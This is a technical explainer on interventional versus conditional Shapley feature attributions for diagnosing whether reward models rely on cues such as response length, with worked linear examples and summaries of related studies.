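# Interventional and observational attributions for diagnosing what reward models rely on

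## Reward models, cues and two ways of leaving a feature out

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number representing how good the response is. Developers train reward models on people's choices between responses and then use the scores to train language models, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also use the scores to pick the best of several drafts and to evaluate finished systems. Most reward models are large language models with some further training, and nobody can tell from their parameters what earns a high score. It may be accuracy, or it may partly be length, bulleted lists, or agreement with what the user already believes. A cue is a property of a response that may sway the score in this way.

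Feature attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs, and researchers use them to estimate how much each cue contributes. Many of these methods compute Shapley values, which come from game theory. The two main versions, interventional and conditional (also called observational), differ only in how they treat the features left out of a calculation, but this difference can determine whether a cue gets any credit.

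### Learning from pairs

The training data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one was preferred. The preference usually comes from a human annotator, but not always. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human judgments, on upvotes from a technical question site, and on pairs of responses that a language model had been instructed to write, one good and one bad.

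Write r(q, y) for the score of response y to prompt q, with y⁺ for the winner and y⁻ for the loser. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | q) = σ( r(q, y⁺) − r(q, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ( r(q, y⁺) − r(q, y⁻) ) over all the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences count, adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt would not change the loss, and the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt.

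Preference data record which answer an annotator chose, but not why. An annotator who picked the longer of two answers may have valued its extra evidence or simply been impressed by its length, and the data would look the same either way. Length and quality tend to go together. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour more detailed responses, which are naturally longer. When quality is hard to detect, a reward model can easily use a correlated property in its place. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that on mathematics problems, Bradley–Terry reward models struggle to learn whether an answer is correct and rely on how detailed the solution is.

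Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe two routes by which this happens. They divide the features of a response into core features, on which the preference depends, and spurious ones. A spurious feature can predict the winner directly, because winners have more of it on average than losers. It can also predict the winner indirectly, by correlating with the core differences between the two responses. Both routes arise from the distribution of the pairs, so collecting more pairs of the same kind does not remove them. The analysis concerns direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, but the loss is the same logistic function of a score difference. It also assumes a log-linear model, which is far simpler than a neural network. Still, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*,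 give much the same account of a reward model with nine billion parameters. They report that surface cues predict the chosen response in its training data and that the model learned to exploit them. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) had already found that reward models pick up non-causal features easily, and that removing those features from the input partly fixed the problem.

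A reward model's dependence on a cue is not always a fault. If thorough answers are better, the model should prefer them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) separates the drivers of quality from their spurious correlates. A dependence is spurious only when the score changes with a cue in a way that the quality of the response does not justify. Judging this requires first knowing whether the dependence exists.

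### What "relies on length" can mean

"Does this reward model rely on length?" runs together three questions, and each calls for different evidence.

How well length predicts annotators' choices depends on the annotators and the data, so it can be measured without a reward model. Singhal and colleagues measured it as the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response. Drawing on those measurements, Wang and colleagues report that the longer response wins 56–63% of comparisons across open preference datasets.

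Does length predict the reward model's score on some set of responses? To find out, one scores the whole set and compares long responses with short ones. For a cue W that a response either has (W = 1) or lacks (W = 0), the comparison is the observational difference:

E[ r | W = 1 ] − E[ r | W = 0 ]

Nothing is held fixed here, so the result depends on the set of responses as well as on the reward model. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which responses with negative sentiment also have more typos and sloppier formatting. The difference between the average scores of the negative and positive responses then reflects typos and formatting as well as sentiment. That difference can be large even if the reward model is completely insensitive to sentiment, and more data from the same source will not shrink it.

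Does the score change when only the length changes? The quantity here is the treatment effect:

E[ r(q, Y(1)) − r(q, Y(0)) ]

Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same response, identical except that Y(1) has the cue and Y(0) doesn't. A dataset normally contains only one of them, so someone has to produce the other. This is difficult when the cue is length, because adding words also adds content.

A feature's correlation with a reward model's scores can easily differ from its effect on them. If a reward model responds only to factual detail, and detailed answers tend to be long, length will predict both the annotators' choices and the model's scores, but padding an answer with empty sentences will not change that answer's score. A reward model could also raise the score slightly for every extra word and still show no correlation between score and length, if the longer responses in the test set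 were also less accurate.

### The Shapley value

A feature attribution explains a model's score for a single response. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) list the response's features, such as its length, number of list items, agreement with the user and correctness, and let f(x) be its score. This is a simplification, because a reward model's input is text rather than a list of features. The attribution assigns each feature xᵢ a number φᵢ, and these numbers together account for the difference between f(x) and a reference score, usually the average.

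Lloyd Shapley proposed the value that bears his name in 1953, as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who come to work that day. Suppose the staff arrive one at a time. When employee i walks in, the profit changes by some amount, and that amount depends on who is there already: someone who shares a skill with a colleague adds a lot by arriving before the colleague and little by arriving after. The Shapley value is the average of these changes over every possible order of arrival. With N for the set of all n employees,

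φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is what i adds to the group S. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since those members can arrive in |S|! orders and the people after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With two features the sum has only two terms:

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ]

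For a model, features take the place of employees, and revealing a feature takes the place of an employee arriving at work. The values add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is the response's score minus the average score. If that average covers many prompts, it includes each prompt's arbitrary zero level, so comparisons within a prompt are more reliable.

Shapley values are popular largely because of a uniqueness theorem. They are the only way to divide credit among features so that the credit adds up to the total, features that contribute equally to every group get equal credit, a feature that never adds anything gets none, and a feature's credit in the sum of two games is the sum of its credits in each. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, points out that these axioms hold relative to the value function v, not the model f. Two people who choose different value functions for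 the same reward model can therefore get different attributions that both satisfy every axiom.

### Two value functions

A reward model can only score a complete response, and knowing only that a response is 600 words long does not determine its score. Computing v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known, therefore requires a rule for filling in the other features.

The simplest rule takes the missing values from one fixed baseline, so the result depends heavily on the baseline chosen. Chen and colleagues show that with a baseline of zeros, swapping which category of a yes/no feature is coded as zero changes the attribution for an otherwise identical model. Most methods instead average over many sets of filled-in values, and they differ in where those values come from.

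The conditional value function draws the missing features as they occur together with the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The interventional value function keeps the known features at their values and draws the rest from their ordinary joint distribution, whatever the known values are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Rozenfeld illustrates the difference with a table of data, and the illustration also applies to reward models. Suppose each row is a response, with columns for length, list items and correctness, and the response to explain is 600 words long. The conditional v({length}) is the average score of the rows with 600 words. For the interventional v({length}), we overwrite the length column with 600 in every row, run the model on each altered row, and average the scores. Overwriting makes length independent of the other columns but preserves the relationships among them, so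 list items and correctness still occur together as they do in the data. The main objection to the interventional version is that some altered rows may describe responses nobody would write, while the main objection to the conditional version is that it can credit a feature the model doesn't use.

If the features are independent, the rows with 600 words have the same distribution of other features as the rest of the rows. The two averages then agree for every S, and so do the Shapley values. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) confirm this with a small linear model in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

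Features in preference data are seldom independent, since long answers tend to contain more detail and more lists, so the two versions generally differ.

The value functions also correspond to two of the questions about length. Suppose a yes/no cue is the only known feature. The conditional v with the cue present, minus the conditional v with it absent, is exactly the observational difference. The same subtraction with the interventional v gives the treatment effect, provided that the feature list covers everything else in the response that the model responds to. Neither calculation uses the annotators' choices. A Shapley value is related to both quantities but equals neither, because it also averages over larger sets of known features.

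### Names to distrust

The terminology is misleading, partly for historical reasons. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley attributions, in 2017. They defined v(S) as the conditional expectation, but that was hard to compute, so they approximated it with the interventional expectation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the interventional expectation was the right quantity all along. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, use the interventional form by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

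The word "interventional" comes from Judea Pearl's do-operator, which distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. Janzing and colleagues separate the true features of an object from the algorithm's numerical inputs, and they intervene only on the inputs. They state that they do not mean causal relations in the world outside the computer. Chen and colleagues prefer the name "marginal" to avoid the ambiguity.

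Other authors use "interventional" for changes to the world rather than to a model's inputs. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, define an "interventional value function" on a causal graph to answer questions such as what would happen to a student's chance of admission if someone changed the family's income. Their formula looks almost the same as the one for model inputs in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), because both use the do-operator. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, call attributions based on changes to the world "causal" because "interventional" already referred to changes to model inputs. In one of their examples, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Season gets no credit if it is only overwritten in the model's input, since the prediction stays the same, but it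 does get credit in a causal graph where setting the season shifts the temperature.

| Where the missing features come from | Names in use |
|---|---|
| Cases that match the known features | conditional, observational |
| Their ordinary joint distribution, whatever the known features are | interventional, marginal |
| A causal graph of the world, after setting the known features | causal, do-Shapley, sometimes "interventional" |

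Even the word "conditional" is ambiguous on its own, because Chen and colleagues (2020) call both versions conditional expectations, one "observational" and one "interventional".

Some papers also misreport which researchers favour which form. Kjersti Aas's and Christopher Frye's groups work with the conditional form. Anupam Datta's group favours the interventional one, as do Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi. An appendix of *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) reverses these lists, although the paper gives both formulas correctly a few pages earlier. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also lists Aas and Frye under "interventional". Because the labels are unreliable, readers can better tell which attribution a paper computed by checking which distribution supplies the missing features in its formula.

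## The same reward model judged by both methods

Take a reward model whose score depends on only two properties of a response, its quality q and its length l:

r = a·q + b·l

No real reward model is this simple, and none can measure quality directly. The example is useful because we know the right answer. One unit of quality adds a to the score, and one unit of length adds b. Both features are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They are also jointly normal with correlation c, so the best guess of either feature is c times the other: E[q | l] = c·l and E[l | q] = c·q.

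### Four subsets

Two features make four possible sets of known features, and each method needs a value of v for all four.

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| length | b·l | b·l + a·c·l |
| quality | a·q | a·q + b·c·q |
| both | a·q + b·l | a·q + b·l |

The methods differ only in the two middle rows. Suppose length is the known feature. The interventional version draws quality from all responses, where quality averages 0 and so adds nothing. The conditional version draws quality only from responses of that length, where it averages c·l and so adds a·c·l points.

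Length's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

Interventional: φ_l = ½[ b·l ] + ½[ (a·q + b·l) − a·q ] = b·l

Conditional: φ_l = ½[ b·l + a·c·l ] + ½[ (a·q + b·l) − (a·q + b·c·q) ] = b·l + (c/2)(a·l − b·q)

Similarly, quality gets a·q under the first method and a·q + (c/2)(b·q − a·l) under the second. Rozenfeld derives the same conditional pair and calls the extra terms difficult to interpret. They can be read as a transfer between the features. Length predicts a·c·l points of quality's contribution, and the second method credits half of those to length. It also credits quality with half of the b·c·q points that quality predicts of length's contribution. These transfers cancel when the two attributions are added, so the total is still the score.

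### Three models that give the same score

Let c = 0.8, and let the response have q = l = 1, so its quality and length are each one standard deviation above average. The three models below all give it 2 points.

| Model | a | b | Interventional (quality, length) | Conditional (quality, length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ignores length | 2 | 0 | 2, 0 | 1.2, 0.8 |
| B, scores length alone | 0 | 2 | 0, 2 | 0.8, 1.2 |
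| C, penalises length | 3 | −1 | 3, −1 | 1.4, 0.6 |

Changing only a response's length would not change Model A's score, yet the conditional method attributes 0.8 of the 2 points to length. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that a feature with a weight of zero in a linear model always has an interventional value of zero, but its conditional value is zero only if the feature is independent of the others. The conditional values still satisfy the Shapley axioms because, under the conditional v, learning the length changes the expected score.

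Chen and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. The interventional attribution to body mass index was zero. With conditional values, body mass index received a share once it was added to the list of features to explain, and the shares of the other features shrank. So a conditional attribution depends on which features the analyst lists. For model A, quality gets all 2 points if length is left off the list, but 1.2 if length is included.

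For model B, credit shifts in the opposite direction, to quality, which receives 0.8 points despite having no influence on the score. Someone who saw only the conditional values would conclude that A and B are fairly similar and that each relies on both features, even though A is what a developer wants and B is useless.

With model C the methods disagree about the sign. Adding length while holding quality fixed lowers the score by one point per unit, and the interventional value is −1. The conditional value is +0.6, which comes from two very different steps:

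- Length comes first. The expected score rises from 0 to b + a·c = −1 + 2.4 = 1.4, because long responses are usually good ones and model C rewards quality heavily.
- Length comes second. Quality alone already implies a score of a + b·c = 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. The response turns out slightly longer than its quality suggested, 1 instead of 0.8, and the score falls to 2, a change of −0.2.

The conditional value of length for this response is the average of 1.4 and −0.2, which is 0.6. It turns positive once c passes 0.5. The sign also depends on the response. With l = 1 and c = 0.8, the conditional value of length under model C is 0.2 + 0.4·q, which is negative when quality q is below −0.5. The same reward model therefore gives length a negative attribution in a long, bad answer and a positive one in a long, good answer.

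*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the gap between the two versions can be large when features are correlated. Here the gap is (c/2)(a·l − b·q), or 0.8 points for A, −0.8 for B and 1.6 for C. For a response above average on both features, the gap is widest when the weights have opposite signs, so reward models that penalise a cue that usually accompanies quality are most likely to be misread. The section on length describes a real reward model that seems to behave like C.

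Heskes and colleagues compute causal Shapley values from a causal graph of the world. These equal the interventional values if a third factor, such as the writer's effort, drives both quality and length, and the conditional values if quality and length influence each other in a cycle. A developer who wants causal values therefore has to know why good answers tend to be long, and can't learn this from the correlation alone.

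### When length and quality can't be separated

As c approaches 1, the conditional value of each feature for the response with q = l = 1 approaches (a + b)/2, which is 1 for all three models. The interventional values stay at (2, 0) for model A, (0, 2) for model B and (3, −1) for model C.

The conditional method's arithmetic is correct here. The scores of A and B differ by 2(q − l), which has a standard deviation of 2√(2(1 − c)). That is 1.26 points at c = 0.8, 0.28 at c = 0.99 and zero at c = 1. At c = 1, the two models give the same score to every response in the data, so a developer could not tell from any amount of such data which one they have. They would need an input outside the data, such as an average answer padded to l = 1, which model A scores 0, model B scores 2 and model C scores −1.

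*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a similar family of linear models, in which two of the three features are noisy copies of one hidden variable. As the noise shrinks, the models become indistinguishable on the data and their conditional attributions converge, but their interventional attributions remain different. The paper also shows that interventional values can grow without limit while the model's output on the data shrinks to zero. With a = 10, b = −10 and c = 0.9999, the score's standard deviation across real responses is only 0.14. For the response with q = l = 1, the score is exactly 0. The interventional method attributes +10 to quality and −10 to length, while the conditional method attributes almost nothing to either feature.

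The ±10 is a discovery if the reward model will ever have to score responses that break the usual link between length and quality, and an artefact otherwise. Training a language model against the scores can produce such responses.

Reber and colleagues raised the correlation between length and sentiment step by step across eleven sets of film reviews. Instead of a reward model they used a sentiment classifier, which should respond to whether a review is positive and not to its length, so it corresponds to model A. In the first set, long reviews were as likely to be negative as positive. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one short. The observational difference between long and short reviews changed substantially as the correlation rose, although the classifier stayed the same. Their estimate of the treatment effect stayed near zero throughout. This was possible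 even in the last set because a language model rewrites each review to a different length and then back again, which supplies the short positive and long negative reviews that the set lacks.

### Two regressions

Researchers also check for length dependence with a regression or a correlation, and these have a version of the same problem.

Regressing the score on length alone gives the slope b + a·c. At c = 0.8, the slope is 1.6 for model A, 2 for model B and 1.4 for model C, so all three appear to reward length, including the one that penalises it. The conditional Shapley value uses this same slope when length comes first, but averages over both orderings. The regression slope therefore includes all of a·c, the part of the score due to quality that length predicts, while the Shapley value includes only half of it.

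*PIKA* (2025) reports a check of this kind on 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. The chosen responses were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, the longest candidate won for 30.8% of prompts (chance would give 20%), and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the main factor in the reward model's decisions. That may be true, but very different reward models can produce a correlation of this size. With a = 3, b = +1 and quality unrelated to length, the correlation is 0.32. Model C, with b = −1, has the same correlation when c = 0.6. A reward model that ignores length has a correlation equal to c, so it would produce 0.31 if c were 0.31.

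Regressing the score on length and quality together recovers b, which is 0 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. These values match the interventional attribution. The regression needs no artificial inputs, but it does need some responses in which length and quality diverge. At c = 1 there are no such responses, so the regression has no unique solution.

It also requires an accurate measurement of quality. Suppose the ratings equal true quality plus random error, and the error has half the standard deviation of quality. With c = 0.8, the coefficient on length becomes 0.66 for model A, which ignores length. For model C it becomes −0.02, so the penalty on length seems to have vanished. This happens because the ratings miss part of the quality, length predicts some of the missing part, and the regression attributes that part to length. If the error has the same standard deviation as quality, model C's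 coefficient is +0.76, and the sign is wrong again.

The regression must also have the right form. A reward model with r = 2q − l² penalizes responses that are unusually short or long, but in these data a linear regression on quality and length gives length a coefficient of zero.

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), which compares ways of controlling length in reinforcement learning, makes an adjustment of this sort. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to a judge's choices between responses, with one term for each trained language model, as a stand-in for quality, and one for the relative length of the two responses. Because each language model gets a single number, the fit does not measure differences in quality between its answers, and the length term can absorb them. This matters less for ranking the training methods, which is the paper's purpose, than it would for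 estimating how much length affects the judge's choices.

The simple slope is still useful, because it gives the right answer to a question that both Shapley versions get wrong. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a classifier with two features. The first contains the signal mixed with noise, and the second contains only noise, which is correlated with the noise in the first. The best linear classifier subtracts some of the second feature from the first to cancel part of that noise. The second feature therefore has a negative weight even though it has no association with the right answer, which makes it a suppressor variable. A reward model could acquire a penalty on length in the same way if it detected quality by counting details and that count also rose with wordiness.

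Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it has some statistical association with the target. By that standard a suppressor should get zero, but both interventional and conditional Shapley values give it a nonzero value. The covariance between the feature and the model's output gives zero, and for standardised features that covariance is the simple slope, b + a·c. The definition suits someone who wants to learn about the data, but it is a poor fit for diagnosing a reward model, because a reward model that subtracts points for length will keep doing so when the responses change.

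### More than two features

For a linear model f(x) = βx + constant, with any number of features and means μ, the interventional value is

φ_i = β_i (x_i − μ_i)

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), from Kjersti Aas's group, proved this formula for independent features. Chen and colleagues note that the interventional version gives the same result when the features are correlated. Computing each value takes one subtraction and one multiplication.

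For the conditional version Chen and colleagues assume that the features are jointly normal, and derive a formula with two matrices, one applied to x and one to μ. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) points out that the second is the negative of the first, which leaves

φ_i = β T_i (x − μ)

The matrix T_i records how much the best guess of every feature changes when feature i becomes known, averaged over all orders. For length in the two-feature example, its rows are (0, c/2) and (−c/2, 1), and multiplying out gives b·l + (c/2)(a·l − b·q). *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent formula for linear models with several outputs. The off-diagonal entries represent the influence of the other features and are zero when the features are independent.

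Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with three features, weights of 1, 2 and 3, and an input of 1 on each. If the features are independent, they get 1, 2 and 3 points. If only the second and third are correlated, at 0.8, the two-feature formula gives that pair 2.4 and 2.6 points.

Computing T_i exactly requires inverting a matrix for every subset of features, so with n features the work grows as n³·2ⁿ. Ten cues make 1,024 subsets, which is trivial, but forty make about a trillion. The matrices don't depend on x, so an analyst can do this computation once and then explain any number of responses with little extra work for each.

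For longer lists, Chen and colleagues estimate the matrices from a random sample of orders. On data with 1,000 genes, 1,000 samples took six hours on a 2018 laptop. They also found that the estimates converge more slowly as the correlation rises, so the approximation is least reliable when correlation is high, which is also when the choice between the two methods matters most. For a reward model and a dozen cues, computing time is hardly an obstacle. The joint distribution of the cues is a bigger problem, because the formula assumes it is normal, and it cannot be normal for yes/no cues such as the presence of a bulleted list.

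## The case for interventional attribution

Both methods are mathematically correct, so the choice between them depends on what an attribution should measure. Janzing and colleagues argue that it should measure how a model's inputs affect its output. They treat this as a causal question that an analyst can answer without knowing anything about causes in the outside world.

### Inputs as causes

The argument starts from a standard problem in causal inference. A hidden factor Z influences three variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and all three influence an outcome Y. Someone wants to know what Y would be on average if they set X₁ to the value x₁ by hand. It is tempting to select the cases where X₁ already equals x₁ and average their outcomes:

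E[ Y | X₁ = x₁ ] = Σ E[ Y | x₁, x₂, x₃ ] · p(x₂, x₃ | x₁)

The sum runs over all values of x₂ and x₃. This gives the wrong answer, because Z links the variables. The selected cases tend to have unusual values of X₂ and X₃ too, and their average outcome reflects all three. The average they want, written with Pearl's do-operator, is:

E[ Y | do(X₁ = x₁) ] = Σ E[ Y | x₁, x₂, x₃ ] · p(x₂, x₃)

Only the last factor has changed. Setting X₁ by hand cuts its link to Z, so its value no longer carries any information about X₂ and X₃. X₂ and X₃ keep their ordinary joint distribution, including any correlation between them, because only X₁ was set. Z doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't need to be measured.

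Janzing and colleagues apply this to a computer program by distinguishing true features from inputs. For a reward model that reads a table of features, the actual length of a response is a true feature, and the number in the length column is an input, normally a copy of the actual length. The true features may influence one another in any way. For example, effort may lengthen an answer, or a word limit may force the writer to leave out details. The inputs do not influence one another, since each depends only on the true feature it copies. Together, the inputs determine the model's output.

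An analyst who overwrites the length column cuts a single link, the one from true length to the input. All the other inputs still copy their true features, so they keep the joint distribution they have in the data. Writing S for the inputs that the analyst sets, this gives

E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. To derive it, we only need to know that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. It doesn't matter whether length causes quality, quality causes length, or something else causes both. Causal Shapley values, however, depend on which of these is true.

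The argument influenced the most widely used software. In *TreeSHAP is not exact*, a GitHub thread about the tree version of SHAP, Lundberg wrote that one can break the dependence between features for causal reasons, without pretending that the features are independent. SHAP's documentation now describes the interventional option as following "the rules dictated by causal inference" and cites Janzing and colleagues. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most common packages use the marginal form. Even *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, which develops the conditional form, says the marginal one has "a principled causal reading". It treats the two as estimates of different quantities and the choice between them as unsettled.

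### A feature the model never uses

Janzing and colleagues' main example is about as small as an example can be. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first one:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

In the data the two inputs always agree. Half the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1).

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | 1/2 | x₂ |
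| both | x₁ | x₁ |

The columns differ in one row. Overwriting x₂ leaves the average output at 1/2, because the model doesn't read x₂. Observing x₂ reveals x₁, and therefore the output. The credit for x₂ follows from averaging the two orders:

Interventional: φ₂ = ½[ 1/2 − 1/2 ] + ½[ x₁ − x₁ ] = 0

Conditional: φ₂ = ½[ x₂ − 1/2 ] + ½[ x₁ − x₁ ] = x₁/2 − 1/4

The last step uses x₂ = x₁. The conditional method therefore gives x₁ and x₂ a quarter of a point each when both inputs are 1 and minus a quarter each when both are 0, although the output depends only on x₁. It would give the same attributions for the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₂. The interventional method gives the whole half point to x₁, and would give it to x₂ if the model used x₂ instead.

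Now let x₁ record whether an answer is correct and x₂ whether it includes a worked solution. A developer would want to know which of the two the reward model rewards, but can't learn this from conditional values. As with models A and B at c = 1, the developer has to test the model on an input from outside the data, a point Lundberg also makes in the GitHub thread.

### The Dummy axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turned the intuition behind this example into a requirement. A feature i is a dummy if changing it never changes the output, whatever the other features are:

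f(x_i, x_rest) = f(x_i′, x_rest) for all x_i, x_i′ and x_rest

The Dummy axiom requires an attribution of zero for every feature that the model f does not depend on. Unlike Shapley's own axioms, which concern the value function v, it concerns f itself.

Interventional attribution satisfies the axiom. If f never changes with x_i, then fixing x_i or drawing it at random gives the same output for every draw of the other features. So v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, and every term in the Shapley sum is zero. Therefore, if an exactly computed interventional value is nonzero for even one response, the model depends on that feature somewhere. Janzing and colleagues prove that the same inference is not valid for conditional values.

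Sundararajan and Najmi also checked the axiom on medical records from 442 diabetes patients. They trained a linear model on ten features with the lasso, a fitting method that sets many weights to exactly zero. Only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement kept a nonzero weight. The conditional method still gave nonzero attributions to the seven unused features. Replacing missing features with a fixed baseline gave all seven an attribution of zero. The interventional method averages over many such baselines, so it also gives them zero.

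The conditional result probably reflects sparse data as well as correlation. Sundararajan and Najmi estimated v(S) by averaging the model's output over the patients who matched on the known features. If a patient's value on some feature is unique in the data, the only match is that patient, so v(S) equals the model's output for that patient once the feature is known. When every value is unique, the first feature revealed gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives all ten features equal shares. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting nearby values as matches, but the attributions then depended on the distance allowed, and they found no clear way to choose it.

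The same thing could easily happen with exact word counts in a few hundred responses. There are better ways to estimate the conditional distribution, but each depends on assumptions about how the features vary together. The interventional method doesn't require estimating this distribution.

### Two tests that could have only one winner

Janzing and colleagues also compared the methods numerically. They used linear models, f(x) = α₀ + Σ α_j x_j, took the true contribution of feature j to be α_j (x_j − E[X_j]), and measured how much each method's Shapley values differed from it.

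The first simulation had three correlated, normally distributed features, one of which had a weight of zero. Each of its 1,000 runs used randomly chosen values for the other weights, the covariances and the input to explain. A second simulation had ten features, three of them with a weight of zero. In both simulations, the interventional values were closer to the target than the observational values, and they were most precise for the features with zero weight.

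The third experiment used smartphone recordings of people's daily activities, with 561 features and 10,299 rows. In each of 1,000 runs, Janzing and colleagues picked four features at random and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. They had no formula for the conditional distribution here, so they estimated it by giving more weight to rows that resembled the input on the known features. The conditional values were again further from the target.

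The experiments had to come out this way, because α_j (x_j − E[X_j]) is the interventional value of a feature in a linear model. The small errors in the interventional values come from estimating averages on a sample. The experiments do show that it is easy to make the methods disagree with real data, although some of the disagreement in the third experiment may come from the rough estimate of the conditional distribution. They don't show that the target was the right one, which depends on the argument about causes.

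Chen and colleagues ran a more practical test. They trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a site where people lend to one another, to predict whether an applicant would default, and then simulated applicants trying to lower their predicted risk. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time from the top. After each step they measured the predicted log odds of default, the scale on which a logistic regression is linear. Following the interventional rankings lowered the log odds far more than following the conditional rankings. Conditional rankings can include features that the model doesn't use, and changing those features doesn't affect its prediction.

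This test favours the interventional method by construction too. With log odds β·x + constant, moving feature i from x_i to its average μ_i changes the log odds by

β_i μ_i − β_i x_i = −β_i (x_i − μ_i) = −φ_i

So each step lowers the log odds by exactly the feature's interventional attribution. If an applicant starts with the largest attribution and works down, no other choice of the same number of features can lower the log odds further. Chen and colleagues note that for a linear model, the features ranked highest by interventional attribution are the ones whose replacement changes the output most.

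The loan test is still somewhat useful because applicants want to know which entries on the form to change, and interventional values show them this for the bank's current model. For Model C from the previous section, quality and length had interventional values of 3 and −1 for a response one standard deviation above average on both. Setting quality to its average would lower the score by 3 points, and setting length to its average would raise it by 1. The conditional values were 1.4 and 0.6, so anyone using them to plan an edit would wrongly expect a shorter response to score lower.

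The applicants in the experiment change only the inputs to the bank's model. A real applicant who raised their income might also change their debts, and the interventional value does not include that effect.

### Looking for spurious dependence

Someone looking for spurious dependence wants to know much the same thing as the loan applicant. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the fault in a reward model for mathematics, where changing the length alone may substantially alter the score even when the quality of the solution stays the same. Its remedy is a reward model whose score is insensitive to such attributes. Both the fault and the remedy concern what happens when one attribute alone is changed, so a reward model that never uses length doesn't have the fault, however strongly length predicts its scores.

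Model A scores quality alone, but a developer who saw its conditional value of 0.8 for length might wrongly conclude that it relies on length and add a length penalty. The reward model would then mark down long answers for no reason, as model C does.

Before SHAP existed, Datta, Sen and Zick argued for interventional attribution in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, using an example about discrimination. A moving company uses software to choose whom to hire, and the software's inputs include each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. These inputs are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. If the software uses lifting ability, the company may have a legal defence that it would lack if the software used gender. To test whether the software uses gender, an analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random draw and checks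 whether the number of women hired changes.

Datta and colleagues applied this to two real datasets, one on income and one on arrests. On each they trained four kinds of classifier, first with gender among the inputs and then without it. The correlation between gender and the classifier's output hardly moved. It ranged from 0.21 to 0.27 with gender and from 0.22 to 0.26 without, and in two of the eight comparisons it rose slightly when they took gender away. Their interventional measure is the probability that a random replacement of gender changes a person's classification. With gender as an input it ranged from 0.012 to 0.149, and without gender it was exactly 0 every time. It has to be 0 in that case, so the informative result is how little the correlation moved. Anyone relying on it could not have told which classifiers had access to gender. (The measure replaces a single input and keeps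 the rest at their real values, so it isn't a Shapley value, but it supplies the missing value in the same way.)

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) objects that examples like these prove little, because trained models use almost every available feature to some degree and truly irrelevant features are rare outside contrived cases. That is very likely true of a reward model built on a large language model. But the problem remains when the weight is small. If model A has a length weight of 0.05 instead of 0, with the quality weight still 2 and the correlation still 0.8, then for the same response the interventional value of length is 0.05 and the conditional value is 0.83. The conditional value would still mislead a developer who wants to rank cues by how badly they need fixing.

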